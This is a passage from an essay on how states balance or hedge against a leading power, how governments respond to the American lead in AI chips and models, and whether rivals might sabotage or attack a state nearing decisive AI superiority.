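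Any member government of the European Union can block most of its decisions on foreign and defence policy. This veto certainly weakened the EU's defence projects, but majority voting could not have made the EU a counterweight to the United States, because its governments did not share a wish to oppose Washington. In January 2003, while France and Germany were resisting the invasion of Iraq, the leaders of Britain, Spain, Italy and five other European countries published a letter supporting the United States.

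China's leaders had more freedom, and they chose to wait. Deng Xiaoping put defence last among his "four modernisations", behind agriculture, industry, and science and technology, and announced in 1985 that China would cut a million soldiers from its army. After the protests and killings of 1989, the Communist Party had good reason to fear that it would not survive a stagnant economy. That fear is an example of government vulnerability, but putting growth first was also a reasonable strategy. China later built up its military, so it seems to have delayed its response more than failed to make one.

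Germany and Japan are the hardest cases for a domestic explanation. Both had functioning states, fairly cohesive societies and broad agreement on foreign policy, so Schweller's theory implies that they would have responded competently to something they feared. Of his variables, only elite consensus can explain their inaction, because few of their leaders thought the United States was a threat. In these cases his theory is very similar to Walt's.

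### What counts as hedging?

Hedging differs from underbalancing because a government may deliberately do less than balancing would require. A hedging government cooperates with a powerful state while preparing for the relationship to go wrong. Nearly every government does a little of both, so the term needs a tighter definition. Haacke complained in 2019 that scholars used so many criteria that they could not agree which countries were hedging.

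In *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement* (2025), Kuik classes a state caught between two competing powers as a hedger if it actively signals that it is not taking sides, spreads its economic and military ties among many partners, and takes measures that offset one another, such as deferring to a power on one issue and defying it on another. A balancer names the danger, sides with one power against the other and builds its policy on an alliance. Kuik found that Australia's defence papers since 2016 increasingly fit a balancer, while Vietnam's and Malaysia's fit a hedger. Neither Vietnam nor Malaysia calls its policy hedging. Doing so would tell a powerful neighbour that they distrust it, which is one of the risks they are trying to reduce.

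Tessman and Wolfe (2011) define a hedger as a second-tier state that faces a single leader and improves its ability to cope with a future clash while avoiding one now. They propose a four-step procedure for distinguishing hedging from hard balancing, ordinary diplomatic friction and the simple pursuit of power, and use China's energy policy as their example. *China’s Strategic Hedging* (2013), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, observes that China has paid a high price for this kind of insurance. That expense suggests a motive beyond economic growth, since oil in a strategic reserve earns little unless someone cuts off supplies.

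The two definitions cover different countries. Malaysia is clearly a hedger by Kuik's definition but hardly one by Tessman and Wolfe's, since it is not preparing for a clash with the United States. China is a hedger by Tessman and Wolfe's definition but not by Kuik's, because it is one of the two powers that Kuik's hedgers are manoeuvring between.

Definitions of hedging against a leader can easily include balancing. *China's Strategic Hedging* counts China's efforts to keep American forces out of the Taiwan Strait as hedging, although they are a clear case of balancing. *Measuring Strategic Hedging Capability of Second-Tier States Under Unipolarity* (Geeraerts and Salman 2016) ranks seven countries on an index that includes military spending and the growth of the arsenal, and puts China first. A country that was openly arming against the leader could also score high on this index.

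Kuik's definition is harder to separate from indecision, because he accepts that hedging may be instinctive and its policies contradictory. A government whose ministries ignored one another could show all three of his signs. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) treat hedging as a strategy for managing risks rather than threats. Combining these ideas gives a usable rule for distinguishing hedging from indecision and balancing. A hedger gives something up now to keep a particular alternative available, because it is unsure whether it will need it. An undecided government has no such alternative in mind, and a balancer has already concluded that the danger is real and acts against it.

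### Vietnam and India

Vietnam has more reason than most countries to fear China, which invaded it in 1979 and claims much of the sea off its coast. In 2014 China moved an oil rig into waters that Vietnam also claims. Vietnam confronted the Chinese ships and denounced Beijing, but it kept talking to China and did not look for an ally. It has since kept the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G networks and delayed some Chinese infrastructure projects.

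Vietnam's defence policy long rested on "Three No's": no alliances, no foreign bases and no siding with one country against another. In 2019 Vietnam added a promise not to use or threaten force, but also said that if another country threatened it with force, it could seek closer defence ties with others. This fallback distinguishes the policy from plain neutrality.

Vietnam has also prepared that fallback. It hosted a visit by an American aircraft carrier in 2018, and in September 2023 it raised its relations with Washington to the highest level in its diplomatic ranking, a level China already held. Three months later it welcomed President Xi Jinping and agreed to join China's "community with a shared future", which made its gestures toward each power less alarming to the other.

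Kuik points out that Vietnam and Malaysia hedge even though both have disputes with China in the South China Sea, while Australia balances without having one. The Philippines also has such a dispute, and it has moved towards balancing. Australia and the Philippines are both American allies, so having a protector seems to matter more than having a dispute with China. Britain once protected Malaysia, but in 1968 it decided to withdraw its forces from the region. Kuik thinks this experience is one reason Malaysia distrusts alliances.

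India is large enough to do more for itself. The introduction to *Light or Heavy Hedging*, by Kuik and a co-author, presents Daniel Twining's study of Prime Minister Modi's early policy, which leaned towards heavy hedging. India then signed agreements with the United States on logistics in 2016, secure communications in 2018 and geographical data in 2020. It also joined Australia, Japan and the United States in the revived Quad, a group that China regards as hostile. After a border clash killed 20 Indian soldiers in June 2020, India restricted Chinese investment and banned TikTok.

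But India stayed in the BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which China helped to found, and it bought Russian air-defence missiles despite the risk of American sanctions. Modi visited China in 2025 after a steep rise in American tariffs. Two months later, India signed a ten-year defence framework with the United States. India has come close to balancing against China, with which it has a dangerous border. It is hedging against the United States because it does not expect an American attack but cannot be sure of American help.

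### When hedging works

Hedging is most attractive when the danger is neither remote nor nearly certain. Suppose that a hostile leader would cost a state 100 if it did nothing. Hedging costs 3 now and reduces that loss to 40, while balancing costs 12 now and reduces it to 10. If p is the chance that the leader turns hostile, the expected costs are:

- doing nothing: 100p
- hedging: 3 + 40p
- balancing: 12 + 10p

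Hedging is the best of the three options when p is between 5 and 30 percent. Below that range the danger is too small to justify hedging, and above it the state does better to balance. If balancing might itself turn the leader hostile, hedging remains the better choice at somewhat higher values of p.

Hedging requires somewhere else to turn, as well as uncertainty about the leader. Korolev, in *When Hedging Fails*, says that a smaller state's success at hedging depends on the protective options it has cultivated, prudent leaders, and uncertainty in the system. Ukraine sought closer ties with both Russia and the European Union for years. In 2013, under heavy Russian pressure, it had to choose between a trade agreement with the Union and Russia's plans for a customs union. It had no ally to protect it when Russia seized Crimea the next year.

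The state must also have time to use its alternative. Finland stayed outside NATO for decades but kept a large reserve army, made its forces compatible with NATO's and said openly that it might apply. It applied within three months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and became a member eleven months later, while Russia's army was fighting in Ukraine. A state might have less time if it were attacked suddenly, or if the leading state's advantage in AI were growing very quickly.

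Hedging can also bring penalties. After Turkey, a NATO member, took delivery of Russian air-defence missiles in 2019, the United States removed it from the F-35 fighter programme. *Strategic hedging by smaller powers* argues that hedging is extremely difficult to carry out, and that a country's strategic culture and leaders' beliefs limit what it can do.

### American allies since 2025

Kuik expected Trump's second term to deepen hedging and spread it to more countries. Several close American allies have since hedged somewhat against Washington. In July 2025 Britain and France said that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, which remain under separate national control. That December Canada became the first country outside Europe to join a European Union scheme that lends €150 billion for arms purchases.

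Canada also turned to China. In January 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff, and expected China to cut its tariffs on Canadian canola in return. Trump soon threatened Canada with a 100 percent tariff if it made a trade deal with China. Carney's agreement was small compared with Canada's trade with the United States, but he accepted some risk of retaliation to make it.

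None of this is hedging by Kuik's definition, since Canada, Britain and France remain in NATO and do not claim to be neutral between Washington and Beijing. They are insuring against the loss of American protection or access to the American market, whereas the hedging states that Tessman and Wolfe describe prepare for a clash with the leading state.

Japan has done less to distance itself from the United States. An agreement that lets Japanese and Philippine troops train in each other's country took effect in September 2025. It would be useful to both countries if American help failed, but they would also have reason to sign it if they worried only about China. For now, the evidence shows allies looking for alternatives to American help more than preparing to resist American power.

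### Weak states or weak pressure?

Major powers usually do respond to military competition. In an exchange of letters that Fiammenghi, Rosato and colleagues published in *International Security* in 2018, Sebastian Rosato and Joseph Parent reported that the great powers they studied between 1816 and 1990 responded promptly to others' military build-ups and innovations about 80 percent of the time. That leaves only a minority of cases for domestic politics to explain.

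Russia, China, Germany and Japan all held back in the same decade, and a shared cause is more likely than four unrelated domestic ones. If each had a 20 percent chance of failing to respond, for unrelated reasons at home, all four would fail about once in 625 times. The calculation is only illustrative, because Rosato and Parent counted reactions to particular build-ups and their data end before unipolarity. The most obvious candidate for a shared cause is the end of the Cold War, which ruined Russia, removed the main threat to Germany and Japan, and left the United States with a lead that nobody could soon close.

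Rosato and Parent also found only six clear cases of external balancing in those 174 years, five of them during wars. Great powers rarely form alliances against a rival in peacetime, so the lack of a coalition against the United States is less surprising than Layne and Waltz made it seem. The departure from the earlier pattern is that other great powers did not build up their arms in the 1990s.

In the same exchange, Jeffrey Taliaferro, Steven Lobell and Norrin Ripsman defended the view that domestic politics shapes how states respond to outside pressure. They added that leaders can pursue other goals when their country's surroundings are fairly safe. On that view, domestic obstacles mattered in the 1990s partly because the danger was small.

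Germany's and Japan's responses to renewed danger in 2022 support them. Three days after Russia invaded Ukraine that February, Chancellor Olaf Scholz proposed a €100 billion fund for the German armed forces. Within four months, parliament had amended the constitution to permit it. Japan began its own build-up later that year without amending its constitution. Obstacles that had seemed permanent gave way once governments were sufficiently afraid of Russia and China.

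Waltz and Layne can therefore claim that in Russia's case, and partly in China's, they were right about the pressure but wrong about the response. That claim doesn't hold for Germany or Japan, because American power never put enough pressure on them to test whether domestic obstacles would keep them from balancing.

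## How are other states responding to the American lead in AI?

Japan and the large European states never tried to match American military power, but in the past few years they have put public money into developing their own AI, as have Canada, India, South Korea and the Gulf monarchies. China is spending far more than any of them and is the only state trying to replace the whole American supply chain. Most of the others are building with American chips, so their programmes can increase the dependence on the United States that they want to reduce.

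### China's chips and data centres

China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign science and technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan*. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* notes that the plan is the first major national policy document in China to mention general AI explicitly, but that it promises only to "explore development paths" for it. Beijing is more firmly committed to reducing its reliance on foreign suppliers than to racing to build any particular kind of AI.

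TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. At that pace China would pass its 2030 target of 9,800 around the end of 2027, so officials either set a cautious target or expect growth to slow sharply.

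In June 2026 Chinese agencies were drafting a 2 trillion yuan (about $295 billion) plan for a national network of linked computing hubs, according to The Business Times' *China prepares 2 trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* (2026). A shortage of chips could well slow the project. The draft reserves 80 percent of the network for Chinese chips, and James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, warned that China might not make enough of them to finish by 2028. Chip companies have also set up a fund about one five-hundredth the size of the draft plan, worth 3.91 billion yuan according to Cao (2026), in *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*.

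Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes fewer and weaker chips than the American company Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Nvidia's chips provide roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei's. A shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need is a large part of the reason. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease by 2028, but also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times.

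Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They used the cooling units visible in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. The estimate is rough, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of the range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has cost about $6.4 billion so far.

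Chinese companies have nevertheless shown that they can train and run large models without American chips. Huawei pretrained a 505-billion-parameter model entirely on its own Ascend processors, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). DeepSeek uses newer Ascend chips to serve customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in a two-hour sample the typical customer waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin, although DeepSeek had already stored most of the text that customers sent, which makes the chips look faster. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028. They describe a trade in which DeepSeek gets computing power that it can't buy enough of elsewhere, and Huawei gets a leading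 developer to show that its chips work.

China's moves to give up American chips are better evidence of balancing than its plans to make its own. *Made in China 2025* set targets for domestic chips in 2015, seven years before the American controls on chip sales, and a country with a huge electronics industry would have had such plans in any case. But in September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. The 80 percent rule in the draft plan would also exclude better chips, including some that Washington might now agree to sell.

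I would call China's chip programme internal balancing, directed more against the American power to withhold technology than against American forces. A government that wanted only the strongest AI industry this year would buy the best chips on offer. Accepting worse chips for a while could also be a way to protect a young industry, but the American controls gave China a reason for urgency that ordinary protectionism lacks. The programme has already weakened those controls. Washington can still limit how much AI China runs, but it can no longer prevent China from building large models.

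### What open release does to an American lead

Chinese developers also release many of their best models as open weights. In April 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of output from its V4-Pro model, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI charged $30 for the same amount and Anthropic $25.

These prices could hurt American companies. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, describes a cycle in which computing power produces better models, better models attract users and revenue, and the revenue pays for more computing power. A cheap model that is nearly as good could divert some of that revenue, but so far there is little sign of this. Fortune also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and limited usage because demand was growing faster than they could meet it.

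Open release does more damage to American leverage over third countries, since a government with its own computers can keep a Chinese model as a fallback. But it also helps Americans. DeepSeek's published software for serving customers has a licence that lets anyone use it, and it runs on Nvidia's latest chips as well as Huawei's. A government trying to weaken the United States is unlikely to choose a method that helps Americans too. The commercial motive is enough to explain open release, since a company that is behind can win customers by giving its model away. Meta, an American company, did the same with its Llama models from 2023. Open release therefore looks like an ordinary business strategy that also has a balancing effect, which would end if Chinese developers took the lead and decided to keep their best models private.

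### National programmes built on American chips

Winter-Levy and Leicht write that the United States and China control 90 percent of the world's computing power. States such as France, India and Britain have capable governments and rich economies but lack the scale to build frontier systems on their own. They get most of their AI from foreign companies that a foreign government could order to stop supplying it, and they will suffer from AI-assisted crime and lost jobs whether or not they share in the benefits.

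| State | Programme | Effect on dependence | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | €20 billion fund for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each (2025) | Less on foreign services, more on American chips | Industrial policy, partly hedging |
| Canada | C$2 billion for computing, including up to C$240 million to help the developer Cohere (2024) | The same | Industrial policy, partly hedging |
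| India | 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years for computing and national models (2024) | The same | Hedging |
| South Korea | A state competition to build a national model, and more than 260,000 Nvidia chips for government and industry (2025) | Less on foreign models, more on American chips | Industrial policy, partly hedging |
| Japan | At least ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) for chips and AI by 2030 (2024) | Somewhat less on foreign chip factories | Industrial policy |
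| United Arab Emirates | A one-gigawatt data centre with OpenAI and other American companies (2025) | More | Bandwagoning |

A government that buys its own chips still depends on its suppliers, but a cutoff would affect it more slowly, because it could keep running an open-weight model until the hardware wears out. Winter-Levy and Leicht think this gains little, because a model needs constant updates to stay competitive. Their claim that AI capabilities "cannot be stockpiled" goes too far, since a government can store a downloaded model, though it will go out of date.

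National models come closer to independence, but even these often rely on foreign technology or investment. In January 2026, South Korea dropped Naver, its largest internet company, from its national AI model competition because Naver's model included a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. France's Mistral has had a Dutch company, the chip-printing machine maker ASML, as its largest shareholder since September 2025. Winter-Levy and Leicht consider Mistral and Cohere useful fallbacks, but see no sign that they are catching up with American and Chinese systems.

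A state that pays for a national model worse than the American one is clearly hedging, since few ministries would choose it while the better model is available. Japan's subsidies are less clearly a hedge because they go largely to chip factories, which Japan would want in case of a war over Taiwan, whatever it thought of the United States.

The European gigafactories are the largest joint project in the table, but they are small by American standards. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. The European fund is about a fifth of that and will take several years to spend, while India's five-year budget is about 1 percent. American spending has grown since then, and at the start of 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest roughly $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres. Europe's Galileo navigation system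 needed only a couple of dozen satellites, but there is no known amount of computing power that is enough for a country.

Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that middle powers should stop chasing independence and form partnerships in which each contributes what it does best. In principle such a group could be powerful, because the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea control several of the chokepoints in chip production. Together they could delay American data centres as well as Chinese ones, which would be external balancing. But Japan and South Korea rely on American troops, and both have joined a technology partnership led by the United States.

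### What members of the American camp get and give up

That partnership is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. Australia, Israel, Singapore and Britain were also among the early members, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in the first two months of 2026. Winter-Levy and Leicht describe the bargain as access to American technology in exchange for contributions to the semiconductor supply chain. The founding declaration is not binding, so members have little means of holding Washington to its side of the bargain.

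The United Arab Emirates made concessions for access to American technology. In 2024 the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Huawei's equipment from its systems, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each. Both countries joined the stronger side for profit, the kind of bandwagoning Schweller describes.

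Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for national AI strategies. One strategy it considers is alignment, which means committing fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Chatham House thinks this is the most coherent course for many middle powers. The advice is sound if the superpower honours the guarantee.

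Britain signed a technology agreement with the United States in September 2025, and Winter-Levy and Leicht count it as a bandwagoner. In December Washington reportedly suspended the agreement over a dispute about British food safety standards. Britain kept its access to American AI, but it learned that the United States would use technology to win concessions on unrelated matters. Chatham House suggests formal partnerships with AI companies, but these would be no safer, because the American government can forbid a company to export.

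### The Vassal's Wager

AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) considers what would happen if AI could do most of the work of AI research. The state with the best AI would also improve its AI fastest, so its lead would grow until it had a decisive strategic advantage. Middle powers could neither compete nor reliably stop the race. One option left to them would be to align with a superpower and hope it wins, which the paper calls the Vassal's Wager.

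An ally's bet on its patron succeeds only if the patron wins the AI race, avoids war with its rivals, keeps control of its own AI and then respects the ally's sovereignty. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* says that the ally would have "absolutely no recourse" if the patron didn't respect its sovereignty. If an ally gives each of the four steps an 80 percent chance, provided that the earlier ones have gone well, the chance that all four go well is 41 percent.

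Staying neutral doesn't remove most of the risks of siding with a superpower. A neutral state would suffer from a great-power war or an uncontrollable AI just as an ally would, and it too would end up at the winner's mercy. Choosing a side might at least help the gentler superpower win, but a state that commits too early loses its ability to bargain.

Forethought, a research organisation, thinks middle powers should bargain now, while the United States still needs their help to stay ahead of China. Chips delivered now are worth more to them than an American promise to share the benefits of AI later, which would be as hard to enforce as a promise of restraint.

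Analysts disagree about how long suppliers' bargaining power will last. AI Scenarios acknowledges that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding supplies, but expects the superpowers to replace those supplies within a few years. Winter-Levy and Leicht think the United States cannot quickly build its own version of ASML's most advanced machines. They are probably right about the next few years, given how long China has been trying to do the same. But if AI made research and manufacturing much faster, suppliers could lose their leverage when they most needed it.

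No American ally has yet taken the full risk of relying on the United States for AI, because the American lead isn't large enough to leave an ally without recourse. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones, so Britain or Japan could still change course, though they would have worse AI for a while and might lose American protection.

### Is there now a partner to gather around?

In the 1990s a state that wanted to oppose the United States had no strong partner to join. China is now a far more credible partner, and Segal describes the AI world as bipolar. But by his figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. Even if every other country had joined China, their combined capacity would have been about a third of the United States'.

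China is also short of AI chips, which potential partners need most. In September, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips around the world because it could not meet demand at home. At the start of December, TechNode reported that Huawei's cloud business was bringing an Ascend computing service to overseas markets. Foreign customers would rent the chips rather than own them, so they would depend on Beijing as others depend on Washington. China has already used rare earths to pressure its customers. Japan and India also worry about Chinese forces near their territory.

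A country can use Chinese AI models without taking China's side. It can run them on American chips without signing a treaty or telling Beijing. The United States therefore gets less leverage from its lead, and other states have less reason to form a coalition around China.

Many governments would rather deal with both the United States and China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, align only on some issues and mediate between rival approaches to AI governance. Malaysia seeks data-centre investment from both American and Chinese companies, and Winter-Levy and Leicht regard it as the clearest case of hedging. They expect the policy to work as long as American and Chinese systems remain compatible and markets stay open. A new American licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia has made the policy harder to keep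 up.

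## Would rivals act before an AI lead became decisive?

A state that cannot catch up with the leader in AI might try to slow the leader down instead. Other governments had no such chance to prevent American primacy, because it came from the Soviet Union's sudden collapse and not from a gradual American rise that they could have opposed. Going to war afterwards would not have brought the Soviet Union back.

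Rivals would probably have more warning of a decisive lead in AI. Developers advertise their progress, analysts compare models soon after release, and officials can read forecasts. A government that believed the more dramatic forecasts might have months or years to change the outcome through negotiation, sabotage or war.

States do not always act on a warning that a rival is gaining an advantage. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, said publicly that new technology was making conventional weapons nearly as effective as nuclear ones. The Soviet Union was a declining nuclear power, well behind in electronics, yet it did not attack the United States to stop it pulling ahead. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power the next year, chose to retreat, seeking arms agreements and cutting the army. People in Moscow may have underrated the danger, since few of them expected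 the whole state to collapse.

### Powell's commitment problem

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually some peaceful division that both would prefer to war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why they may fight anyway. When power is shifting, the rising state has to promise not to exploit its strength later, and no higher authority can enforce that promise.

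Suppose a leader and a rival divide benefits worth 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy 20 percent of them and give the winner the rest. Each side has an even chance of winning today, but by next year better AI will raise the leader's chance to 90 percent.

1. If the rival fights now, it has a 50 percent chance of getting 80 a year, which is worth 40 a year on average.
2. If it waits, the leader can expect 72 a year from a war (90 percent of 80) and will not settle for less. The rival can then count on at most 28 a year.
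3. The leader can try to buy peace by giving the rival all 100 this year. After six years, the rival has received 240 in total whether it fought or waited. From then on, fighting is better.

A permanent deal that gave the leader 55 a year and the rival 45 would be better for both than war now, from which each expects only 40. But next year the leader could get 72 by fighting, so it would no longer accept 55. The rival foresees this, so it attacks now, while it still has an even chance of winning.

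If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the rival fights when

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in the leader's chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than 0.2. With the same losses from war, any rise of more than 25 percentage points would be enough. If war destroyed half of the benefits, no rise would be enough, because it would have to exceed 100 points.

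The shift also has to be sudden. If the leader's chance rose by 5 points a year for eight years, the rival would grow steadily weaker but never have reason to fight, because each year it would lose less by waiting another year than by going to war. Powell contrasts such gradual change with the loss of a mountain pass or a river, which can alter the military balance at once. A lead in AI would be more dangerous if it grew suddenly, for example because AI took over AI research and progress sped up sharply.

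A war between nuclear powers could easily destroy more than half of what both sides value, so Powell's condition gives little reason to expect one. Covert sabotage might do the attacker far less harm. Powell modelled wars in which one side eliminates the other, so his condition applies only loosely to sabotage, but it suggests that attacks which do the attacker little harm are a greater danger than open war.

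### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if a state tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. The rivals would use covert sabotage if possible and open attack if necessary. They would fear for their survival because they would be at the state's mercy if it kept control of the AI, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control.

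Each state would expect this, so none would dare to bid openly for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and hard to protect. Building data centres underground, for instance, could take three to five times as long. They also oppose proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, because China could watch the site by satellite and would respond.

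Their historical precedents only weakly support this argument. They cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials who considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and China in 1964.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim retaliates after it has happened. Under MAIM, a government would have to attack research that had not yet harmed anyone because it judged that the work was about to become too dangerous. No obvious line separates a commercial training run from a bid for dominance. The threat must also be public to deter anyone, but sabotage works best in secret. A developer whose project failed for ordinary technical reasons might blame a foreign government.

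Hendrycks and colleagues recognise some of these problems. They want governments to tell one another which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres away from cities, and agree not to fortify the centres. Their model for this agreement is the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable. But the superpowers signed it after both had large arsenals, whereas a leader in AI would be giving up protection while it was still ahead.

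### Why rivals might hold back

Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller and two colleagues are more sceptical in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025). According to RAND's summary, they consider preventive war along with five other dangers: new opportunities for aggression, cheaper wars, domestic upheaval, accidents and bad advice from AI. They conclude that none is likely to cause a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and institutions reduce the risk further.

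Rivals could also benefit from letting the leader go first. Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), suggests that China might let American companies take the lead, and then copy what works and put it to better use. China would then have more reason to spy on American laboratories than to attack them, because an attack would cut off its supply of ideas. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use AI that a private company had developed.

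The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 offers some support for Mueller's suggestion. The Soviet Union knew about the American bomb project before the first test and feared how the United States might use the weapon. It stole designs and hurried its own programme, but did not attack. However, it was allied with the United States for most of the war and had little ability to attack American laboratories, so its restraint is only weak evidence about what China would do.

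A rival may also expect less from the leader's AI than the leader does. In the same volume, James Fearon argues that even much better AI would give a state limited power to coerce a country with a well-prepared nuclear force. If rivals agreed, Δ in Powell's condition would be small and they would have little reason to attack. But a government might still act if it wrongly believed its nuclear force was about to become useless.

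Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge that preventive war is unlikely, but less so if one state has already developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They think a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one. Powell's model may explain why. A state with a monopoly is at its strongest and expects its advantage to shrink, so it has a declining state's usual motive to attack before it weakens. It would also know better than an outsider what the technology could do. The danger of attack could therefore continue after the lead became decisive, with the leader as the attacker.

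### What an attack could achieve

Clark (2025), discussing Burdette and Demelash's work in the newsletter *Import AI 430*, writes that governments that understand what advanced AI might do can prepare for it, but may also be more inclined to attack a rival that is close to building it. Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate AI's military potential. He concedes that Washington has little influence over such claims, because companies seeking investors have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

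Mueller expects outsiders to find it hard to track progress towards AGI precisely. Spies could give rivals some of the missing detail. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that American companies could keep their secrets from another superpower without years of effort and the loss of many foreign researchers. If they are right, China could detect a breakthrough early, but it could also copy much of it and would then have less need to attack.

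Poor visibility can also lead rivals to attack by mistake. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces the work of the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that a sudden build-up need not cause war if rivals can see it clearly, because the threat of attack then deters it. When a state can build in secret, its rivals may attack on suspicion, and they may be wrong. Debs and Monteiro's main example is Iraq in 2003, where the invaders found no active programme to build weapons of mass destruction. A rival might likewise attack over an American AI breakthrough that was still years away.

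A rival would also have to decide what to attack. Data centres are large, expensive and hard to hide, and Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard tests. Knowledge is much harder to destroy, because developers can keep copies of a model in several places and their researchers remember which methods worked. American AI is also spread across many companies and sites, so destroying one site would achieve little.

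Attacks on nuclear programmes have delayed them by very different amounts of time. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger secret programme that lasted until the Gulf War of 1991. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges in about 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. Syria, however, does not appear to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

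A short delay could matter more in AI because the follower may be only months behind. If a rival six months behind set the leader back nine months, it would move three months ahead. But the rival would have to set back every leading American company, or the next one would take the lead. The surviving companies would then rebuild with better protection and probably with military help, so the rival would have to attack again against stronger defences.

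Iraq, Iran and Syria had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, but a missile attack on data centres in the United States would risk nuclear war and be impossible to disguise. An attacker could hope to conceal a smaller attack, but Mueller notes that it may also do less damage. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) adds that retaliation in kind would be a poor deterrent, because a state that is losing the race might happily give up its own AI projects to destroy the leader's. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and its rival might not believe the threat.

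In a 2026 online debate, one participant cited the United States in 2000 as a hegemon that could police the world without a serious rival. Another doubted that even then the United States could easily have stopped a Chinese AI project. China was far weaker but already had nuclear weapons, and Russia might have felt threatened by an American attack on China. This doubt seems justified, and if the United States could not safely have bombed Chinese laboratories at the height of its primacy, China today could hardly do the same to laboratories in California.

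A rival therefore looks unlikely to attack openly unless it expects something close to its own destruction. Espionage is the most likely response, and limited sabotage is plausible. Neither would reliably stop a leader, so the evidence does not support the claim that MAIM already prevents a bid for dominance.

### Removing the motive

Some of MAIM's critics want to make attacks less rewarding instead of threatening more of them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy, written for RAND, would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who reached AGI first. But resilience can make a rival more anxious, because it removes one way to stop a leader that breaks its word. Mueller points out that a state cannot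 maximise both its own protection and the reassurance its vulnerability gives rivals.

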